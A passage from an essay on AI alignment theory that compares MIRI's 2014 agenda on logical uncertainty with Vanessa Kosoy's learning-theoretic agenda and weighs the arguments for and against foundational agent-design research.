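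If he is right, logical uncertainty should come first because it is the more general problem. But his division has no obvious place for uncertainty about what the laws of physics are, and physicists do experiments largely to reduce that uncertainty.

Soares thought he and the advisers disagreed mostly about other questions. He expected aligning smarter-than-human systems to be very hard without a principled understanding of how they reason, and he thought basic research could change which kind of advanced AI people build first. The advisers were less convinced of both claims. Someone could agree with Soares on both and still hold the learning view.

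### Kosoy's agenda

Kosoy shares MIRI's aim of a mathematical theory of agents. In an interview with Will Petillo, she said that she arrived at infra-Bayesianism by thinking about logical uncertainty, although she could later motivate it in more general terms. Logical uncertainty isn't one of the main problems in her agenda, which starts with five shortcomings of AIXI:

- It ignores limits on computation.
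- It has no guarantee of doing well in each particular environment.
- It can value only what it observes.
- It treats its own viewpoint as special.
- It doesn't help us recognise which real systems are agents, or what they want.

Her agenda has at least 18 numbered directions, one of which is agents that learn about programs by running them. She lists it under the problem of traps, which are mistakes an agent can't undo. Suppose you must press one of two buttons, once. In one possible world, the left button earns you a dollar a day forever and the right button costs you the same. In another, the buttons are swapped. No learner can have low regret in both worlds, so a theory that allows traps needs another standard for judging learners.

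Removing traps doesn't guarantee fast learning. Suppose an agent earns rewards only after typing a 20-bit password, and can try as often as it likes. There are about a million possible passwords, so it needs about 500,000 attempts on average. Yet the password takes only 20 bits to write down, and an agent that knew the password could enter it in 20 keystrokes. A 40-bit password doubles both of these numbers but multiplies the average number of attempts by about a million. This rules out a regret bound that grows only as fixed powers of the two numbers.

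The two agendas ask different questions about similar subjects:

| Subject | MIRI's questions in 2014 | Kosoy's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Possibilities | What is possible for a reasoner who hasn't found every contradiction? | How can an agent learn when all its hypotheses leave something out? |
| Starting credences | Which prior over sentences of arithmetic can a program approximate? | Which prior is rich enough for the real world but still allows efficient learning? |
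| Success | What makes reasoning under logical uncertainty reliable? | How much reward does the agent lose, and how much data does it need? |
| Other agents | How can an agent trust a successor that reasons as it does? | What can learners achieve when they can't simulate each other? |

Kosoy described three ways her theory could be useful. Researchers could combine it with a future theory of deep learning, use it to design new algorithms that they understand from the start, or design practical systems by analogy with simpler algorithms that have proven properties. Her example of the third was deep Q-learning, which has little theory of its own but is modeled on ordinary Q-learning, which has a good deal. The adviser who preferred research like double Q-learning would probably find this more persuasive than a guarantee about behavior in the limit of infinite time.

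### Since the two agendas appeared

According to Kosoy, MIRI has turned to outreach and policy because its leaders believe dangerous AI will arrive before anyone can finish the theory. But she told Petillo that she expected such systems to be decades away. She also argued that successful policies would only delay them, and that developing the theory is the best use of the extra time.

Research continues on both approaches. Levine's 2026 review of mathematics for AI safety still presents logical induction as one answer, and Kosoy and Pathak published their efficient learner the same year. Kosoy later commented that her agenda still has more problems ready to work on than researchers to work on them.

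Another reader of the agenda thought it overrated compared with plans to have AI systems do the safety research. A third saw those plans as a reason for more theory, because somebody has to decide which problems the automated researchers should solve. Soares and Fallenstein had similarly argued in 2014 that it is risky to hand over a crucial task before understanding exactly what it is.

### Arguments about foundational research

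*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) collects the arguments for and against MIRI's approach. It identifies four distinct arguments in favour, which people had often confused with one another.

The most modest claim is that the work produces some useful knowledge. For example, Wei Dai argued that decision theory can help us understand how an AI system with a flawed decision procedure might fail. Even if the claim is true, the work doesn't necessarily deserve priority over other safety research.

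MIRI's researchers have mostly argued from "deconfusion", learning to think clearly about something that now confuses us. Yudkowsky compared aligning AI without understanding it to trying to reach the Moon before inventing calculus. Even an imprecise theory might be enough to avoid the worst mistakes.

The other two arguments require a precise theory. One is that such a theory would let engineers build an agent from the ground up and know how it reasons. The other is that it would let them predict roughly what any agent will do, including one someone else built by methods nobody understands. Rice and Manheim compare these two uses to "there exists" and "for all". Engineers who choose their own design need the theory to cover at least one advanced system, but to predict arbitrary agents they need it to cover every one.

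Critics doubt that the theory will be precise enough or that anyone could use it. Rohin Shah argued that MIRI's theories will remain too imprecise to support further layers of theory and engineering. Paul Christiano suspected that the details of good reasoning are messy. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy observed that AIXI and Solomonoff induction don't seem to have been applicable to real AI systems, and thought a theory of this kind might be too demanding to use in practice.

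None of these objections depends on whether logical uncertainty is a separate problem. Dewey's objection applies to Kosoy as much as to MIRI, since her agenda starts from AIXI. Shah's also applies to her hope of designing practical systems by analogy, because an analogy with a well-understood algorithm is less reliable than a proof.

The arguments for studying logical uncertainty depend to different degrees on whether it needs a separate theory. An agent built from the ground up needs sound methods for reasoning about computations it hasn't finished, but a theory of learning might supply them. The goal of predicting arbitrary agents is also compatible with either view, and Kosoy's fifth problem is a step towards that goal. The argument from deconfusion depends most on the answer. If people are confused about logical uncertainty because it is unlike anything in learning theory, they probably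 need to study it directly. If it is ordinary learning with limited computation, they might understand it just as well by studying learning algorithms. Richard Ngo made a related objection, that safety research on machine learning also reduces confusion.

Foundational research could also do harm if it helps people build more capable AI before they know how to align it. Dai gave this as a reason for no longer working on decision theory. The risk seems greater if Kosoy's agenda succeeds, because efficient learning algorithms would be useful to anyone building a powerful agent, while a logical inductor is too slow to run. Kosoy takes the risk seriously and declined to speculate to Petillo about what would make AI more powerful.

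### Whether the choice makes a difference

The choice of view may matter little, because both groups keep running into the same problems. For example, if Alice and Bob each predict the other by simulation, Alice has to simulate Bob simulating Alice, and so on without end. MIRI's researchers treated this as a problem of self-reference, while Kosoy treats it as a failure of realizability, since neither agent can include the other in its hypothesis class.

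In 2016, Jan Leike and two MIRI researchers offered a solution that uses reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Kosoy objects that there are many such oracles and all the agents must use the same one, so somebody would have to coordinate the agents' designs in advance. A solution that didn't require this coordination would help both programmes.

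The people overlap as well. MIRI has helped fund Kosoy's research, and her early work on optimal estimators was among the results that Open Philanthropy planned to send to reviewers in 2016. Her route to infra-Bayesianism also suggests that treating logical uncertainty as a separate problem can be productive even if it turns out not to be separate.

One argument that the answer matters for research priorities is that researchers are scarce, and the answer affects which theorems they try to prove. People who treat logical uncertainty as a problem about sentences and proofs may spend years on obstacles that only theorem provers face. Troll Bridge may be one. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers thought that the difficulty of proving one's own reasoning sound probably wouldn't affect an agent that judged its reliability from experience, as people do. Soares mostly agreed, and noted that people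 more or less trust themselves. He still thought the work was useful, because a practical method that approximates an unworkable ideal probably won't work well either.

The learning view could misdirect effort too. Someone who measures success by regret has little reason to study questions whose answers never affect the agent's rewards, such as how confident to be in an open conjecture. Researchers who need efficient algorithms are also pushed towards simple environments. Kosoy and Pathak's learner, for example, is far from able to reason about programs.

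The choice therefore affects the order of the work more than the list of problems. The disagreement about standards has larger effects, because researchers who accept any finite delay look for different algorithms than those who want a regret bound. But someone who holds the separate-theory view can also demand guarantees with deadlines. The reviewers in 2016 mostly asked for results that apply to a reasoner with a fixed budget, and both programmes still need such results for reasoning about programs.
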